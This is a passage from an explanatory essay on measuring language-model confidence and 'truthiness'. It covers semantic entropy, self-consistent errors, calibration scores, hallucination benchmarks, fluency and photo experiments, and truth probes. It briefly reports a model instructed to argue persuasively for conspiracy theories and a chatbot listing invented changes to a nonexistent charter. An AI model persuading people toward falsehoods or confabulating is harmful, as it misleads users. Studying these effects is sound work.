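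The objection is fair for a base model. But post-training can reward a model for stating percentages that match how often it is right, so we need to measure whether a particular model's percentages are informative. Those of small models mostly aren't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. A model may also contain better information than it states, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signal of accuracy and the stated confidence lie in nearly perpendicular directions.

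### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently on another run. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in the sampling that its answers can differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
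2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

SE = −Σ p ln p

To estimate p, a builder can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the token probabilities are hidden, each group's share of the samples works about as well.

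Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

If all ten samples were worded differently, the entropy calculated from exact wording would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, no matter how many of them meant the same thing.

Entropy describes the question as a whole. To score one claim, a builder can use the share of samples that fall in its group, which here is 0.6 for the most common answer. High entropy doesn't always indicate error. If the question is "Name a French novelist", ten samples might contain ten different names, all correct.

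The test covered five sets of questions and six older models, including LLaMA 2. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

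The result depends on how the answers are grouped. When a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", the procedure counted these as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

Sampling settings also affect measured entropy. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.922 bits. A model that gave "D" a probability near 1 would almost never give such varied answers under the same settings. The two measurements probably used different settings, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks.

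### When every sample repeats the same myth

If all ten samples credit Colbert with inventing "truthiness", they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. The samples agree because the claim is plausible to the model, and they would agree just as much if it were true. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar said that it won't catch mistakes a model makes consistently.

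*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous sets of samples were wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors separately. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They then measured how well each method separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied between samples. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA):

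| Method | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

Semantic entropy almost inevitably fails to detect self-consistent errors, because their entropy is about zero and no correct answer can have less. P(True) detects them better, but still poorly.

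Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A second model can help catch self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. I expect more overlap on a myth that appeared in thousands of both models' training documents.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which also affects how often their answers agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, using Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, this probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model when reasoning was on. It rose in all ten comparisons across five datasets and two model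 sizes.

Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right by a factor of 2.7 on average. So although disagreement among samples is a weaker sign of the errors that remain, there are fewer of them. Text probability also became less dependable. In the smaller model, a high answer log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

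### Scoring credences against outcomes

For the Colbert claim, a model could produce a high text probability, a high P(True), a stated confidence of 95% and a semantic entropy of zero. A builder couldn't detect the mistake from these numbers, because they all come from the same model. The builder needs labels from outside the model, such as an entry in an old dictionary.

A builder can score a set of credences if the claims are labeled true or false. Let p be the credence in a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². The log score is the average of −ln p for true claims and −ln(1 − p) for false ones. A lower score is better on both.

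In the table below, system A takes its articles at face value and system B weighs the reliability of their sources. The credences are invented, except the two for Colbert, which come from the earlier example of 100 articles.

| Claim | True? | A: credence | A: squared error | A: log score | B: credence | B: squared error | B: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
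| Colbert invented the word "truthiness". | No | 0.90 | 0.8100 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| There are 2 D's in LADDER. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| Jane Austen was hanged for murder. | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Average | | | 0.206 | 0.63 | | 0.004 | 0.05 |

A system that gave every claim a 50% probability would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. Because of one confident error, system A scores only slightly better than that.

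If the builder instead takes the labels from the most common answer in the articles, the Colbert claim would be labelled "true". System A's Brier score would improve to 0.006 and system B's would worsen to 0.249, so the test would reward a system for reproducing plausibility.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns. If that probability is q and the system reports p, its expected squared error is

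q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The log score punishes extreme confidence more. Raising the credence in a false claim from 0.99 to 0.9999 moves the squared error only from 0.98 to nearly 1, but doubles the log score from 4.6 to 9.2.

A calibration curve shows where the errors lie. The builder sorts claims into bands by stated probability and compares the average probability in each band with the share of claims that turned out true. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) did this with a frontier model's forecasts of whether it could settle 87 open conjectures in geometry:

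| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9. It was overconfident in every band, often because it had treated a plausible partial argument as a full proof.

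The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such a table as the gap between the two percentages in each band, averaged over all the items. Here it is about 51 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would get. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the model's ranking of the problems was useful even though its percentages were not.

Conversely, a system can have an ECE of zero and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

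### Calibration in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions were private, so the models could not have trained on them. They covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model chose one of four options and stated a percentage.

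Guessing at random and stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

The volunteer probably judged confidence better than this near-tie suggests, because answering more questions correctly also improves the Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored about 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Varying the stated confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and the model's by only 0.040.

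Models' calibration depends heavily on the questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and found average calibration errors of 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while some other models were typically off by 70 to 90 points. But on *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures, the expected calibration error was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting and 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When most models stated more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time. *MSQA* calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but it is reasonable only compared with that of the other models.

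More recent models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material buried the evidence.

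### Factual errors in recent models

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures factual errors with a set of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the design. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, models answer without search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to decline if they aren't confident. A separate model grades the answers. Unlike most tests, this one subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

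net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined or got partly right. In 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%).

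Artificial Analysis (2026) reported figures for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The current page for its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
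| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. The share of wrong answers has fallen by about three quarters, even on a harder set of questions, mostly because the models' knowledge has grown. Of the questions Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't get right, it still answers more than half incorrectly.

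Other models decline to answer much more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

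Models still get some easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models answer an easy question correctly on every attempt. The leading model scored 92.4%. The exam repeats questions, much as semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, but it also checks the answers against a key, so a model can't pass by repeating the same mistake.

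### Correcting a model's percentages

A builder who has a set of a model's answers marked right or wrong can use it to correct the model's stated confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers on clean documents with a stated confidence between 90% and 100%. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right, so a system could report 83% for similar answers. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar correction to the token probabilities of early assistant models by adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The models then became fairly well calibrated on several tests.

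The correction works only for questions like those in the labelled set. An estimate of 83% would probably be far too high on *MSQA*, where most models were right no more than half the time at such confidence levels.

It also makes the same correction to every answer with the same stated confidence. If a model gives 98% to both the claim about Caracas and the claim about Colbert, both are corrected to 83%. That may be accurate as an average over many such claims, but it is too low for Caracas and far above the 1% that the evidence in the earlier example supports for Colbert. Separating the two claims requires information that the stated percentage doesn't contain.

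## Measuring how true a statement sounds to people

None of the numbers a language model gives for the Colbert claim measures how true the claim sounds to readers. A builder has to ask readers, and a simple poll isn't enough because truthiness covers only those who accept the claim because it reads well. If 70% of readers call the claim true, some may do so for that reason, but others may remember a news story about it or be guessing.

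Experimenters isolate how true a claim sounds by keeping the claim the same and varying something that gives no evidence for or against it, such as a decorative photograph. Psychologists call such additions nonprobative. The experimenters randomly choose which claims each person sees with a photograph, so on average, people who see a claim with a photograph know as much about it as people who see it without one. If people call the claim true more often when it has a photograph, the photograph caused the difference.

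This method measures how much truthiness one feature adds. It can't measure a sentence's total truthiness, because every sentence has some wording and some typeface, so there is no neutral version to compare it with.

### Bias and discrimination

The experimenter should use both true and false claims. A photograph that raised "true" responses only for the true ones would be helping people to tell the two apart, which is what evidence does. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, gives a separate number for each effect. Let H be the share of true claims that people call true and F the share of false claims that they call true. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. Then

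d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ measures discrimination, and is zero if people can't tell true claims from false ones. The bias, c, is zero if they lean towards neither answer and negative if they lean towards "true".

The percentages in this example are invented:

| What people see | True claims called true | False claims called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
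| The claim with a decorative photo | 68% | 48% | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| The claim with a relevant page from a reference book | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Without the photo, z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.40) = −0.253, so d′ is 0.506 and c is 0. With the photo, z(0.68) = 0.468 and z(0.48) = −0.050, so d′ is 0.518 and c is −0.209. Discrimination therefore stays near 0.51 while the bias shifts by about 0.21 towards "true". The page from the reference book more than triples discrimination and leaves the bias unchanged.

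If half the claims are true, people are right 60% of the time with or without the decorative photo, because the photo raises their accuracy on true claims by 8 points and lowers it on false claims by 8. If nine in ten claims were false, the photo would lower their overall accuracy from 60% to about 54%. If nine in ten were true, the photo would raise it to about 66%. An accuracy score can therefore fail to show the effect of truthiness, or make it look like an improvement.

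### The photo experiments

In the first experiment of a 2012 paper by Newman and colleagues, 92 psychology students in New Zealand saw 80 celebrity names, one at a time. Half the names were fairly familiar, and half the celebrities were alive. Half the names came with a photo of the celebrity at work, such as one of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and the others judged "This famous person is dead". They had three seconds for each name.

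The photos raised belief in both the "alive" and "dead" claims, and the experimenters found no reliable difference between the two effects. An experiment with 48 Canadian students and a new set of names had the same result. Students could reasonably have treated a photo of someone visibly alive as weak evidence that the person still is, but then the photos should have made "dead" claims less believable.

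The photos reliably affected judgments about unfamiliar names but not about familiar ones, as one would expect if people rely on a feeling when they have no relevant knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the difference in the photos' effect between familiar and unfamiliar names was statistically significant only in the Canadian experiment.

People also tend to trust photographs in themselves, so the next experiment showed 54 students unfamiliar names with either photos or descriptions of what the photos showed. Key's description was "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised "true" responses about as much as the photos did, so the effect doesn't depend on people's trust in photographs.

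The last experiment used trivia instead of celebrities. Seventy students judged statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", half of which appeared with a photo of the subject (here, macadamia nuts). Photos again made people more likely to respond "true", mainly for difficult statements that only 40% to 60% of people judge correctly.

In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), people judged trivia claims, half of them with photos, and judged the same claims again 48 hours later without any photos. The claims first shown with photos seemed truer both times, by about the same amount. A system that removes a misleading illustration after the reader has seen it may therefore not undo its effect.

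### When the effect disappears

Newman, Garry and colleagues, in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, ran eight more experiments, all of which also used photos that had nothing to do with the claim. The statement about macadamia nuts, for instance, sometimes came with a photo of a trash can. The experiments differed mainly in which kinds of photo each person saw. The table gives the average shift in bias relative to claims without photos, with positive numbers meaning a shift towards "true":

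| What each person saw | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
|---|---|---|
| A mix of related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| No photos on half the claims, and only one kind of photo on the rest | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| The same kind of photo on every claim, or no photos at all | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The first row combines three experiments and each of the others combines two. In the last row, both shifts are small enough to be due to chance, although about 600 people took part. A photo made a claim seem truer only to people who also saw claims without photos.

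The effect is small where it exists. The shift of about 0.16 is smaller than the one in the invented example. In another experiment, 65 British students rated false statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true), and related photos raised the average rating from 5.06 to 5.25.

Newman and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check whether people stop looking at photos that appear with every claim. Each person saw either photos throughout or none. People who saw photos took slightly longer to respond, in the last quarter of the session as well as the first, so they don't seem to have learned to ignore the photos.

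### Fluency and repetition

The usual explanation for these results is fluency. A photo of macadamia nuts makes a sentence about them easier to picture. People notice the ease but not its source, and take it as a sign that the sentence is true. The effect depends on the statement being easier than expected. Someone who sees a photo with every claim comes to expect that ease, so no claim stands out.

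Alternatively, people may treat the photo as a sort of evidence, since a speaker presumably had some reason for showing it. One pilot subject, thinking aloud, accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because the nuts in the photo "kind of look like peaches".

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, in *When photos backfire*, tested claims for which the two explanations predict different results. They asked people to judge statements about prices three months in the future, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". People assess a comparison by first thinking about its subject, the shrimp, and then comparing it with the roses. A photo of shrimp should therefore make the statement easier to process, and a photo of roses should make it harder. If people were treating photos as evidence, either photo should make the statement seem truer.

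In the first of two experiments, with 603 participants, people accepted 57.7% of the statements shown with a photo of the subject and 53.1% of those shown with no photo. They were less likely to accept a statement shown with a photo of the other item in the comparison than one with no photo. Across both experiments, the subject's photo raised acceptance only if the subject was hard to picture without it, and the other item's photo lowered it only if the subject was easy to picture. These results support the fluency explanation and not the rival one, at least for comparisons.

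They also mean a builder can't predict truthiness from a checklist. A related photo can raise belief, lower it or have no effect, depending on what it shows, how easily the reader could have pictured the subject without it, and what else the reader has just seen.

Repetition works in a similar way. People process a statement more easily the second time, and they tend to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Zhang and colleagues list color contrast and rhyme among the other things that make statements easier to process and more believable. Neither is evidence that a statement is true, and repetition is evidence only when it comes from independent sources. The 90 imagined articles about Colbert count as only one piece of evidence, but a reader who sees several of them still gets the full effect of the repetition.

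The effect of repetition, like the photo effect, disappears when experimenters show one group only repeated statements and another group only new ones. People who notice why a statement feels easy to process also tend to discount the feeling, or even overcorrect for it. A truthiness score measured on unsuspecting readers may therefore be too high for readers who know they are looking at an advertisement.

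### Explanations from chatbots

A chatbot's answer usually comes with an explanation, which could affect belief in the same way as a photo. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that each answer from three models, the newest a version of GPT-4o, was correct. When participants read the ordinary explanations without seeing the models' token probabilities, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities. Announcing the published version, UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the models' accuracy.

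In a second experiment, with 179 participants, the researchers kept each answer the same and had the model write its explanation in nine styles. Each style combined one of three confidence levels (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with one of three lengths (long, short or only the statement of confidence). For GPT-3.5 the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so neither the length nor the stated confidence indicated whether the answer was right, but participants had no way of knowing this.

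Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. In the terms of the worked example, length changed the bias but not discrimination. Phrases such as "I am sure" also raised confidence, and "I am not sure" lowered it.

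Unlike a photo of macadamia nuts, an explanation can contain a mistake that an expert could find, but few of the participants were experts. In the multiple-choice part of the research, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A doctor, however, might well benefit from a longer explanation of a diagnosis.

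Each participant also saw a mixture of styles. The effect of length might shrink for someone whose chatbot always writes long answers, as the photo effect did when every claim had a photo. The experiment can't show whether this happens. The question matters commercially because most people use one or two chatbots and get used to their style.

### Fluent errors

Users rate an eloquent AI system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, which summarizes research by the university's communication scientists. The two systems differ in both style and accuracy, so the equal ratings are ambiguous. Users may have noticed the errors and penalized them about as much as they rewarded the eloquence, or they may have paid little attention to either style or accuracy.

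To tell these apart, a builder needs ratings for all four combinations of style and accuracy. Suppose the two tied systems, one eloquent but incorrect and the other curt but correct, both score 6 out of 10. If an eloquent, correct system scores 8 and a curt, incorrect one scores 4, style and accuracy affect the ratings equally. If those two also score 6, neither affects the ratings. The first result would be more encouraging, because it would mean that users can detect errors and would act on them if the style were plainer.

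In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were good. One chatbot used 1,551 words to answer a question about a delayed bus that another answered in 386, and the evaluators did not always object to the padding. They also mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth.

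In the third round, the questions referred to things that don't exist. When asked about changes to a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed some changes to it. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators rely more on surface cues as tasks become denser, but their study is too small and loosely controlled to establish that. The evaluators belonged to the research team, the questions and forms changed from round to round, and nobody varied fluency while keeping the content fixed. An evaluator might have missed the problem with the charter because they were tired, or because the answer had already got the main point right. The study is more useful as a warning about labels. If three academics who knew they were looking for errors confused correctness with depth, a column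 headed "correct" in a ratings file may not measure correctness.

A friendly manner can have a similar effect to fluency. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm style made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Yet Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite chatbot made people less likely to fall for its errors. Even though warmth and politeness seem similar, a builder who measures the effect of one can't safely assume that the other works in the same direction.

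### False evidence is a separate problem

People can also believe a falsehood because someone has given them false reasons for it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. The model substantially changed average belief in both directions. The truth had no consistent advantage, although arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes. People also rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory.

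A participant who adjusts their beliefs after hearing an invented statistic is responding to what looks like evidence, and may be reasoning quite well from it, so this isn't truthiness in the sense used here. When the researchers instructed the model to provide only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that much of its persuasiveness came from the content of its arguments, since the instruction would still have allowed a persuasive tone. A builder who wants to protect users from invented evidence has to check the claims in an argument, which a truthiness score doesn't do.

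### Predicting truthiness as a separate output

To predict truthiness, a system needs to learn from people's responses. The quantity it can learn directly is J, the probability that a reader from a certain group will respond "true" to a certain claim in a certain presentation. But J includes what readers know, so it is not yet truthiness. One simple way to divide it up is

z(J) = k + m

where k reflects how readers judge the plain version of the claim and m is the shift that the presentation adds. In the invented example, k is 0.253 for the true claims and −0.253 for the false ones, and the photo's m is 0.21 for both. The system would report m as its estimate of the truthiness that the presentation adds.

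Suppose 75% of readers would accept the plain statement that Colbert invented "truthiness", which gives k = 0.674. If a photo of Colbert at his desk has the same m as in the example, J rises to about 81%. The system's credence should stay at about 1%, because the photo is no evidence about the word's history. Its estimate of plausibility shouldn't change either. The claim's text probability can't replace m, because it is the same with or without the photo.

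The real m won't be a constant. It depends on how familiar the claim is, on what else the reader has seen and on who the reader is. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do. Subject matters as well. In the largest of the chatbot experiments, with 5,151 participants, Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that displaying a confidence level or sources affected how accurate people first thought an answer was, but that people were skeptical of medical answers whatever the display. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. (A source can be real evidence, so only part of its effect would count as truthiness.)

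The training data therefore need to record the exact presentation, what the reader already knew about the subject and what the reader saw beforehand. Readers also need to be randomly assigned to versions. In ordinary web pages, the true claims may also be the better illustrated ones, so a system trained on them could learn to predict truth or plausibility instead of truthiness. The builder needs reliable truth labels too, but only to balance the set and to check that m is about the same for true and false claims. The system should train on whether each reader responded "true".

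The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 48% at the usual significance level, an experimenter needs about 600 independent judgments of each version. Testing 1,000 claims individually, each with and without a photo, would take 1.2 million judgments. The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues collected about 7,200, or roughly 800 for each of its nine styles, which is enough to estimate the average effect of a style. But those judgments covered more than 1,000 questions, so each question averaged less than one judgment per style.

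A practical system would have to learn from many claims how features such as length, wording and familiarity affect people, then apply this to new claims. The builder can test it by withholding some claims and some readers, predicting J for each version, and calculating the Brier score of the predictions. Each "true" response counts as 1 and each "false" as 0. A system could score well by predicting k alone, so the builder should also compare the predicted change between two versions of a claim with the actual change in readers' responses.

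Developers already have many approval ratings from users, which they also use in post-training. These ratings are a poor source for m, because users usually rate whichever answer they get. If users rate longer answers higher, the ratings can't show whether they liked the length itself or the longer answers were better.

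## Reading a truth signal from a model's internal activity

A builder who has a copy of a model, not just access to its answers, can record its activations while it processes claims and fit a probe to them. Even if the claims about Caracas and Colbert get the same stated confidence, they might produce different activations, and a probe could then tell the claims apart.

### Building a probe

1. **Collect labelled statements.** They should be settled facts that the model probably met in training. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, took true statements from tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by copying a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). The wording needs balancing too. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave each country about the same share of the false statements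 as of the true ones, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.
2. **Choose a layer and a word position.** A model has a separate list of activations for every token at each layer. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers in two models. Layer 20 worked best in one and layer 16 in the other. Many builders use the last token of the statement, because by then the model has processed all of it. Marks and Tegmark checked this choice by copying activations from a true statement into the model's processing of a false one, one layer and position at a time. Copies made at the end of the statement, including at its full stop, were among those that moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE". The builder should compare layers on statements kept apart from the final test, since the best of many layers will look better than it is on the statements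 used to pick it.
3. **Record the activations.** The builder runs each statement through the model once and saves the numbers at the chosen layer and position. There were 4,096 of them in Azaria and Mitchell's models. The model itself doesn't change.
4. **Fit the probe** to the saved numbers and their labels.
5. **Test it on topics it has not seen.** Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic. With 4,096 numbers per statement and only a few hundred statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on its own training data means little.

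### Two kinds of probe

The simplest probe averages the activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and those of the false statements, μ⁻, and takes the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To score a new statement, the builder subtracts the overall average from the statement's activations x, multiplies each number by the corresponding number in θ and adds up the products. The result is written θ·x, and a positive score means "true".

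A logistic probe also gives each activation a weight, but it finds the weights by trial and adjustment:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The training procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average log score on the labelled statements. The output p estimates how often statements with such activations were labelled "true" in the training set, though it looks like a credence. It may therefore be badly calibrated on other kinds of statement.

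Suppose a model has only two activations, x₁ and x₂, and the builder has recorded them for eight statements:

| Label | x₁ | x₂ | Difference of means: 4x₁ | With correction: 5x₁ − 4x₂ | Logistic: 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 3 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| True | −1 | −3 | −4 (wrong) | 7 | 1 |
| True | 3 | −1 | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| True | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| False | 1 | 3 | 4 (wrong) | −7 | −1 |
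| False | −5 | −3 | −20 | −13 | −7 |
| False | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| False | −3 | 1 | −12 | −19 | −7 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0) and the score is 4x₁. This score classifies six of the eight statements correctly. It misclassifies the other two because something besides truth, perhaps the topic, raises or lowers both activations together.

Marks and Tegmark describe a correction for this, which replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ. The covariance matrix Σ records how the activations vary among statements with the same label. Here, each group's activations differ from its average by (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so

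Σ = [5 4; 4 5], Σ⁻¹ = (1/9) × [5 −4; −4 5], Σ⁻¹θ = (20/9, −16/9).

Dropping the common factor of 4/9 leaves the score 5x₁ − 4x₂, which classifies all eight statements correctly. A logistic probe with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 also classifies them all correctly. For the true statement at (1, 1), its output is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Doubling both weights would raise that to 0.88 and improve the log score, and doubling them again would improve it further, so builders usually add a penalty for large weights.

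If truth lies along x₁, the plain difference of means points exactly in that direction, and the two more accurate probes tilt away from it to cancel the effect of the topic. The tilt improves accuracy on statements similar to the training statements, but can reduce it on a subject where the topic affects the activations differently. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the correction only for test statements from the same set as the training statements.

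### The first probes

In the earliest of three influential studies, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels because they wanted a method that would still work where people can't judge the answers. They relied instead on a property of truth: if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

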